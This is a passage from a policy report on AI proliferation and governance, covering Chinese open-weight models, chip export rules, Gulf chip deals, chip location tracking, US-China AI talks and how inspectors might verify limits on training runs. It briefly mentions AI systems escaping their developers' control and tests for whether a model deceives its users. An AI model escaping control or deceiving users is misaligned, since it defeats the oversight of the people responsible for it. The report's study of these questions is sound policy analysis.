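American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company was using Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight models. Price is one attraction. According to Aspen Digital, the software companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 did well against leading American models at investigating cyberattacks and finding software flaws, at half the cost.

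The American government could refuse to let its contractors use Chinese models. This would restrict who may use a technology in America, unlike the chip controls, which limit access abroad. It would be easier to enforce than a general ban on downloading, because the government can write conditions into its own contracts, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model.

Poorer countries may have more trouble refusing Chinese models. A commentary in Lawfare compares China's open models with the subsidised telephone equipment it once sold abroad. The weights are free, but running them requires chips, data centres and other parts that China would also like to sell. A government that chooses an open model to avoid depending on Washington could become dependent on Beijing for those parts, although it would keep the model.

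### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to contain dangerous AI abilities indefinitely would fail. She accepts that models may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons. But she argues that while a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the few developers with enormous computing clusters, one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power station, has to cover more people every year because the computing it needs keeps falling.

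Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed to build a nuclear weapon fell each year. Inspectors could start by watching mines and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Non-proliferation would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this period, governments and companies would strengthen whatever the ability threatens. They might help water and power companies improve their security, build the best models' skills into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024)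 had made a related argument that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Better forecasting can lengthen the buffer by starting it sooner, and modest restrictions can do so by delaying its end. Toner therefore approves of companies keeping new models private for a time, and she thinks chip controls can also help limit how many developers reach the frontier. The argument doesn't apply to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to those. Toner also admits that very fast progress could leave too little time to adapt.

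Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to make software safer. But they concede that there was first a bad period when teenagers could knock major websites offline.

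### The attacks of autumn 2026

The rise in AI-aided cyberattacks in autumn 2026 is an early test of this approach. The warnings came in good time. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the June shutdown. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint call to action. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the call to mean the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

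The rise fits Toner's claim that such abilities spread. An order like the one in June could not have stopped an attacker using an open model. Denial can still hinder attackers who use closed models, such as the group Anthropic exposed in 2025, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off their access.

The rise is less encouraging for adaptation, because it came after several months of very public warning. Finding 10,000 flaws doesn't help a hospital that hasn't installed the fixes. IAPS thinks attackers have stronger incentives than defenders to automate their work, and fewer barriers to doing so. Before the attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan had explained that governments neglect defence because improving security takes money and cooperation from thousands of organisations, whereas the executive can restrict a model with one decision. Governments are therefore drawn to restriction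 even when it achieves less.

Nobody knows how much worse the autumn attacks would have been without Glasswing's repairs or the limits on Mythos. The attacks count against relying on adaptation alone, but they don't show that a stricter ban would have worked.

### Restricting the most dangerous models

Supporters of restriction think bans can be useful even if some people evade them. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that government safety reviews mean little if a developer can publish a model that has failed one. It compares the claim that only bad actors would ignore a ban on open weights to the slogan that outlawing guns leaves only outlaws with guns. The comparison partly holds, since a ban could deter careless or unskilled users even if a foreign intelligence service got round it. But it is weakened by the fact that model files are easier to copy than guns, so a single leak can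 make a model available to everyone.

Banning open weights is much more practical before they are published than afterwards, because very few developers can train a model near the frontier. The case for a ban is also stronger in biology than in computing, because a software company can issue a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best and a single attack could kill millions. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control those without restricting AI. That is true of today's attackers, but such controls depend on DNA suppliers and laboratories tightening their checks, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

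Defenders of openness also object to who would decide what is released. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely, because limited release gives large companies the best protection first. Lawfare adds that limited release makes a developer's claims about a model harder for outsiders to check. Controls also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. The *Progressive* case never settled how far the government can go to block publication of dangerous technical information.

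The two sides are closer on timing than they first appear. Toner finds that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two, and she supports some delay herself. Even a one-year delay would be a considerable change, because the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. American law alone could not impose it, since most of the developers who would have to wait are in China.

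## Sharing AI chips and models under conditions

Most countries that want American AI chips are not rivals of the United States. They want AI for business and public services, and if American terms are too harsh they can turn to China. The United States has tried something like Atoms for Peace with these countries, offering chips and models in return for promises about who will use them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

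In October 2024 the Commerce Department began letting foreign data centres apply for pre-approval to receive advanced chips. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, operators might have to describe their customers and security, and their governments had to promise to keep the technology safe. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this idea worldwide by dividing countries into three groups.

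Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing restrictions. Everyone else went into a middle group, which Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes included Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Singapore and Poland. The basic limit for each middle country was a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to 2027:

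790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Middle countries had several ways to get more chips. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exemption for small orders that let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. A government could double its national limit by signing a security agreement with the United States. A local company that passed a security review could acquire up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could also apply for a general approval to build in middle countries, but they had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing in the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle country.

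Approved companies had to report on their chips and meet American security standards. Hughes Hubbard & Reed, an American law firm, described this as voluntarily accepting American jurisdiction in return for access to frontier AI.

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, presented the rule as a way to share AI's benefits with partner countries, but many partners focused mainly on the limit it set. Poland, a NATO ally, was in a lower group than Germany. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Chip companies had also lobbied hard against it. The Commerce Department promised a replacement, but Morrison Foerster notes that it never fully established one. The department did not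 formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026.

Since the main provisions never took effect, nobody can say whether the conditions would have worked. The rule only partly fit the governance model, because the United States wrote it alone and the middle countries had no say in the limits they faced.

### The Gulf agreements

Trump was in Riyadh on the day his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Two days later the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies. G42's yearly share would have been twice the Emirates' basic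 three-year limit under the rule.

In return, the Emirates promised to prevent diversion, align its national security rules with America's, and invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it was getting. G42 had already agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The first approvals were much smaller than the headline figures. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. That month Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the Emirates and licences for 60,400 more. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), these equal about 6,800 and 19,000 H100s.

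These figures come from the companies and governments making the deals. American officials can demand records from the companies, but no equivalent of the IAEA checks the chips and reports to other countries.

### The American AI exports programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI, including chips, data tools, models, security and applications. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and confusion in the rollout. By July 2026 groups of companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November the department selected 33 groups, led by 19 companies.

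American diplomats will offer foreign buyers the packages from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The chosen groups also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for government financing. But selection is not an export contract (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026), so in its first 16 months the programme had mainly produced a list of packages on offer. A second route, for companies seeking help with a single deal, opened on 30 November.

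The conditions on buyers come mostly from ordinary export law. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the AI exports programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. That seems right, because a buyer has little reason to make promises for something it could get without them.

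The Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access to chips on the same day it announced the 33 groups. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for chips that an American company could install in Malaysia without one. American ownership is therefore the main condition for sharing chips in Malaysia and the four other countries that the rule singles out.

### Location, customers and the off switch

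A supplier that attaches conditions to a chip needs to know where the chip is and who is using it. To check location, a server at a known place can send the chip a coded question, which the chip answers with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

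If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so they can't make a distant chip appear close unless someone extracts its cryptographic key. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested, and a disconnected chip doesn't reply at all.

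Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location in roughly this way. The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

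The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the methods, which could include location signals and periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips first. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors sometimes visit at short notice for the same reason. On 8 December a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill containing three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Swedish news site Techkoll lists the Chip Security Act among the three (*Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Congress had not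 yet voted on the text.

Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. To prevent this, suppliers have to identify the customer. Cloud access had been outside American export controls since a 2009 advisory opinion, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

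The rule also applies after a chip's first sale. If an owner resells restricted chips, or starts providing a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, the new arrangement may need a licence even if the owner had no part in the original export. The rule works only if companies investigate enough to identify the real customer, which Megaspeed's suppliers did not do.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer at once, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown showed in June 2026. Nvidia says it has no such power over chips it has sold. Some researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless the owner regularly renewed a digital licence. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, and Nvidia denied that they could. Merely suspecting a hidden shutdown feature can lead a foreign buyer to look for another supplier.

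| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' ownership, for advanced chips and large-scale computing | In force since November 2026 |
| Identity checks on all foreign customers of American cloud companies | Proposed by the Commerce Department in January 2024 |
| Location checks by signal | Optional software from Nvidia; a possible requirement in pending law |
| Audits of exported chips at the buyer's site | Possible under some existing approvals; a possible general requirement in pending law |
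| Cutting off a cloud customer | In use |
| Chips that need a renewed licence to keep working | Research proposal |

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a fuller bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing the benefits of safe systems widely. They would also commit to working together, including through export controls, to stop countries outside the agreement from undercutting the first two commitments.

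This differs from American policy because the suppliers would also limit themselves. The nuclear powers promised something similar in the NPT and put it off for decades, so O'Keefe is sensible to start with the suppliers' own conduct.

Hatz sees three obstacles to any such plan. AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, so the parties would struggle to define what the recipient must not have. Competition gives the leading countries a strong reason to put speed before safety, which makes their promises hard to believe. And restricting outsiders' access to chips could deepen the division between blocs and provoke an arms race.

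Hatz suggests "if-then commitments" as a partial answer. The parties agree in advance which abilities are dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Development continues unless tests find one of these abilities, in which case the developer must take agreed precautions. This gives the bargain a clearer limit than an amount of computing power would. But the parties would still have to trust the tests, which a developer could run badly or keep secret.

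### China's offer

In July 2025, days after Trump published a plan centred on winning the AI race, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also released an action plan calling for countries to cooperate on developing and regulating AI, and offered to help poorer countries build up their own AI. Chinese companies already give away the weights of their best open models.

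In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) regard the organisation as an attempt to write rules that would slow the United States while China ignored them. They oppose all AI arms control, and they infer China's motives more than they document them. Still, a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, as the Soviet Union would have if the United States had destroyed its atomic bombs in 1946.

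Open Chinese models appeal to poorer countries because China attaches so few conditions. Anyone who downloads one can keep it without accepting inspections or promising not to resell it. For the same reason, China has no control over how people use the models. Its leverage would have to come from selling the equipment that runs them.

### What the recipient gives up

The bargains look quite different when compared on what they ask of the country receiving the technology.

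| Bargain | What the recipient gives up |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons, and privacy for its civil nuclear material |
| AI Diffusion Rule, middle group | Chips above a limit; its approved companies accept American reporting and security rules |
| Agreement with the Emirates | Some dealings with China, control of most of the imported chips, and money for American data centres |
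| American AI exports programme | Little beyond obeying export law |
| Chips for Peace | Freedom to develop frontier AI without safety rules |
| China's open models | Nothing formal |

The NPT requires its non-nuclear members to forgo nuclear weapons. Among the AI bargains, only Chips for Peace, which is just a proposal, would place a comparable limit on what a country builds for itself. The Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power a middle-tier country could have, but a company with American approval could still have used its share to train dangerous models. The main condition of the Gulf agreements is distance from China. This may keep chips away from Chinese companies, as intended, but it does little to make AI safer in the countries that receive the chips.

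### Three objections to sharing

Dodge and Hochberg argue that sharing spreads the capability it is supposed to control, and point out that some technology and trained people from Atoms for Peace ended up in weapons programmes. The nuclear record partly supports them, but it also suggests that sharing is most dangerous when the supplier keeps few ties to the buyer after the sale. By that standard, publishing a model's weights is the riskiest way to share AI, because the supplier has no control over them afterwards. Selling chips outright is somewhat safer, since they soon become outdated and the buyer has to come back for new ones. Renting out computing is safest, because the supplier can see who the customer is and end the service.

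But the methods that give a supplier the most control also make the recipient most dependent, and recipients come to resent that. Shortly before the November rule, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that tighter American controls would shrink demand for AI computing across South-East Asia, according to iNews24, a South Korean news site. Malaysia is considering its own law to supervise data centres and powerful chips, which could help American enforcement or give Malaysia more say over it. It is also building two separate national AI systems, with American and Chinese technology, according to Techkoll. India's Homi Bhabha similarly played nuclear suppliers off against one another in the 1950s.

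Conditions can also lapse when they cost the supplier money. Chip companies helped defeat the Diffusion Rule before anyone had to comply with it. The Gulf agreements may last even if G42 breaks its promises, because American companies will own much of the computing capacity in Abu Dhabi and Emirati money will pay for data centres in America. Cutting G42 off would therefore hurt American investors and cloud companies too. The United States waived its sanctions on Pakistan when they interfered with other aims, and it could also choose not to enforce its conditions on G42.

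### Giving a rival safety methods

A country that would never sell its best chips to a rival may still want the rival's systems to be safe. In the early 1960s American engineers developed coded locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States stood to benefit if the Soviets had such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech.

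The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics. A government can pass on a simple idea from a distance and let the rival's engineers work out the details. Sharing a complex safety system requires long contact between experts, who may be unable to explain it without discussing how their weapons work. This contact requires trust and gives spies an opportunity.

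In the 1990s, American nuclear laboratories worked with Chinese and Russian ones on how to guard nuclear material and verify disarmament. They limited the risk by agreeing in advance what they could discuss and by sharing procedures instead of weapon designs. The Chinese exchange ended in 1999, the year a congressional report accused China of stealing American weapon secrets. The Russian programme continued until 2005.

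Pakistan was wary for a different reason. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but that Pakistani officials feared any American device inside a warhead might contain a secret kill switch. Chinese regulators had the same worry about Nvidia's chips. A rival is more likely to accept a safety method that it can build and inspect itself.

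Some AI safety methods meet that test. Developers can publish a way of testing whether a model deceives its users, and a rival can try it on its own models without revealing them. Other methods depend on detailed knowledge of a frontier model, and sharing those could reveal how to build one. A method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly for safety, and it also helped make chatbots commercially successful. Tests for whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon are probably a better place to start, because both governments want to prevent that and the results do little to improve a model. The tests may still need some secrecy, since a detailed list of dangerous questions and correct answers would help a terrorist.

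## Agreements on AI and the means of checking them

By December 2026 the United States and China had promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep talking. Neither had accepted a limit on its own AI development, so inspectors would have had nothing to check. Other governments want much more, and researchers have worked out in some detail how inspections might work.

### What both governments confirm

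Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Officials had discussed AI at trade talks a few days earlier, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held one meeting with China on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

After the visit, each government published its own account. The two accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word on two points. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

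The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement calls it AI. The difference is trivial, but it's a reason to be careful with claims that only one government reports.

Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to use the channel. Public statements also do not specify who will staff it or what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

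In April 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident for more than two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months the IAEA's members had agreed on a convention that defines which nuclear accidents a country must report and what it must tell its neighbours. A channel between two governments for reporting AI incidents needs similar definitions, and probably needs them more, because an AI model that escapes its developer's control releases no fallout, and the other government may learn of it only if someone reports it.

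The other government also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What only Washington reports

During the September visit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He sounded different eight weeks later, after meeting Xi for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries were gathering. He told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

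The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a second understanding, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Even a clear rule would be very hard to verify, because a software change can let the same drone fire without waiting for an order.

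China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions, so it neither contradicts nor confirms what the Americans said. By contrast, in November 2024 both governments announced that Biden and Xi had agreed humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

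In Shenzhen, Trump also attacked regulation, though reports of his words differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposes "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposes "globalist" regulation. The first version leaves little room for guardrails of any kind, while under the second he could still make a bargain with Beijing alone. Either way, he was rejecting the sort of international body that other leaders had asked for in September.

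The most likely next step is modest. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

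### Appeals from other governments

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Under their proposal, companies would have to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. Governments would agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and call countries together when AI passes agreed levels of ability.

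Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore signed the call. The United States and China, which do most frontier development, did not, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. The signatories still have some leverage, because the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines and Singapore is a centre of the chip trade. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement of his own when Britain chairs the G20.

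In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

### Who would join, and what they would give up

The most familiar proposal is an "IAEA for AI", and Haydn Belfield worked out one version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, and an international agency would certify that the rules were good enough. Under a companion agreement, which Belfield compares to the NPT, only certified countries could import advanced chips. A country such as Brazil would have to accept outside checks on its regulators or lose its supply of chips. The Nuclear Suppliers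 Group eventually imposed much the same condition on buyers of reactors.

Others want the power to stop development altogether. In 2025 Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global "pause button" for computing power. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how much training they could do, governments would track them from factory to user, and large training runs would need licences that regulators could withhold. MIRI, an American research group that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence, published a stricter draft treaty the same year. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips.

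Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find strong precedent for only three kinds of international arrangement governing powerful military technologies: non-proliferation combined with rules on use, limits that the parties verify, and an international monopoly.

| Arrangement | Who joins | What they give up | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA and NPT for AI | Countries that want to buy advanced chips | Freedom to leave frontier developers unregulated | Loss of chip imports |
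| Global pause button | Every country that makes or uses many AI chips | Training above a cap, and full control of their own chips | Limits inside the chips, licences and export controls |
| Non-proliferation and rules on use | AI powers and everyone else | Outsiders forgo the technology; AI powers forgo some uses of it | Suppliers' controls, and fear of retaliation |
| Verified limits | Rivals of similar strength | The same capability on each side, and some secrecy | Each side's ability to resume |
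| International monopoly | All countries able to build frontier AI | National frontier projects | Collective action against any national project |

Withholding chips would work well against countries that import them. It would not restrain the United States, and it will restrain China less as Huawei's chips improve. An international monopoly would be easier to monitor because any national project would itself be a violation, the same reason the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants gave for atomic energy in 1946. But it would require the leading countries to hand over more than any other arrangement would, and the United States and the Soviet Union refused to do that even when there were very few bombs to give up.

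For these two countries, the realistic penalty for cheating is that the other country stops complying too. That deters cheating only if the other country finds out in time to catch up, so deterrence depends on how quickly and reliably each could detect a forbidden training run.

### The size of a training run

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's 2025 law on frontier models. A cheat wants to finish such a run in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it achieves 40 per cent of that:

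989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 15.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 operations per chip

10^26 ÷ (6.2 × 10^21) ≈ 16,000 chips

Each chip uses about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so the site needs about 20 megawatts. The assumptions are realistic. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s and reported that the chips ran at 38 to 43 per cent of their maximum speed.

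Sixteen thousand chips is a lot for a smuggler to collect but very little for a great power. The Colossus 2 data centre could complete the same run in about two days, while a developer with 758 H100s, the limit in the American rule of November 2026, would need more than ten years.

### Counting the chips

An inspector would start with the chips, because very few factories can make them. Each chip would get an identity number when it left the factory, and its owner would have to report where it was. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the register and go and look. If a country had 3 million registered chips and had secretly moved 16,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one missing after *n* checks would be:

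1 − (1 − 16,000 ÷ 3,000,000)^*n*

That reaches 95 per cent after about 560 checks, a manageable number. Chips are also far easier to count than plutonium in a reprocessing plant.

AI chips do break, however. Faulty H100s interrupted Llama 3's training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, even if only one fault in ten was permanent, a country with 3 million chips would lose some 18,000 a year, more than the hidden site needs. A country could report diverted chips as scrap, so inspectors would also have to see the broken chips.

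The bigger difficulty is establishing the starting inventory, because nobody registered the chips already sold. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of smuggled chips in China is very uncertain, but that many chips would supply around fifty sites of this size. China would also have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips. Nuclear inspectors had the same trouble accounting for North Korea's early plutonium, and for AI the problem grows with every year that counting is delayed.

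### Declaring the data centres

Next, each government would list its large data centres, with their owners, power supply and number of chips. Outsiders can check such a list fairly well for the biggest sites, whose capacity Epoch AI already estimates from satellite pictures and building permits.

The hard choice is how large a computing cluster must be before a treaty covers it. Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to report any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The 16,000-chip cluster would have been far too small to report. A treaty would need a much lower threshold, which would also cover many ordinary commercial data centres.

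### Checking what they run

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can't see whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Researchers have suggested several ways to find out, and the more reliable ones are generally more intrusive.

The least intrusive method is to measure electricity use and network traffic. In pre-training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Customers' questions arrive unevenly, and a small group of chips can answer each one. This difference is becoming less useful because much of post-training now consists of having a model produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, which looks a lot like serving customers from the outside.

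An agreement could also restrict the cables that connect chips. If inspectors allow only slow connections between small groups of chips, the owner can still run finished models but will struggle to train a large one. Inspectors can check the cables by looking at them. But honest owners could not switch their chips between running models and training large ones.

Yonadav Shavit proposed the most thorough method in 2023. During training, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change at all. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would choose a few parts of the run at random, repeat the calculations on machines they trusted, and compare the results with the fingerprints. A developer who had secretly trained something else could not produce a matching record.

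Repeating a small sample takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. But the inspectors' machines must handle the real weights and data, which the developer most wants to protect. Chips also round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so even accurate records won't match the repeated results perfectly, and inspectors have to accept small differences.

### Looking for hidden sites

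A careful government that wanted to cheat would do the forbidden training run outside its declared data centres. Satellites are good at finding gigawatt sites, but a 20-megawatt site uses no more power than many factories, and a government could put the chips inside a factory or underground. Intelligence agencies would have to look for other signs, such as orders for transformers and cooling equipment, or well-known engineers who stop publishing. They would also hope for a defector like Chang Hsien-yi, who told the CIA about Taiwan's secret plant.

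An agreement also needs a way to investigate suspected violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested one. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a demand for access to their own bases in return.

A developer could also divide the run among several small sites. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the limit in the example, so it shows only that the method works on a small scale. Splitting a frontier run would make it slower and harder, but each site would need less power.

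### The shrinking target

Better software makes each of these tasks harder. The table shows what a developer would need to match the first model in later years if software improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, or threefold, the lower estimate. Both cases use the same H100s and another six-month run.

| Years later | Chips and power, threefold yearly gain | Chips and power, tenfold yearly gain |
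|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000; 20 MW | 16,000; 20 MW |
| 1 | 5,300; 7 MW | 1,600; 2 MW |
| 2 | 1,800; 2 MW | 160; 0.2 MW |
| 3 | 590; 0.7 MW | 16; 0.02 MW |

At the faster rate, the hidden site would shrink to two servers in three years. That figure is probably too low, because developers short of chips tend to catch up more slowly than Ho's average suggests. Even at the slower rate, the cluster would fit under the November rule's limit of 758 chips within three years.

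MIRI's draft treaty sets very low limits and restricts research on more efficient training. Both measures follow logically from the numbers, but the research restriction would mean policing what scientists may study and publish, as the "born secret" rule did for nuclear weapons, in a field with far more people.

A more modest agreement could cover only frontier models and accept that older capabilities will spread. It would keep limiting only the largest training runs, which will need huge sites as long as more computing gives better models. Inspecting those sites might then allow the time for adaptation that Helen Toner wants.

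### Seven inspections or three

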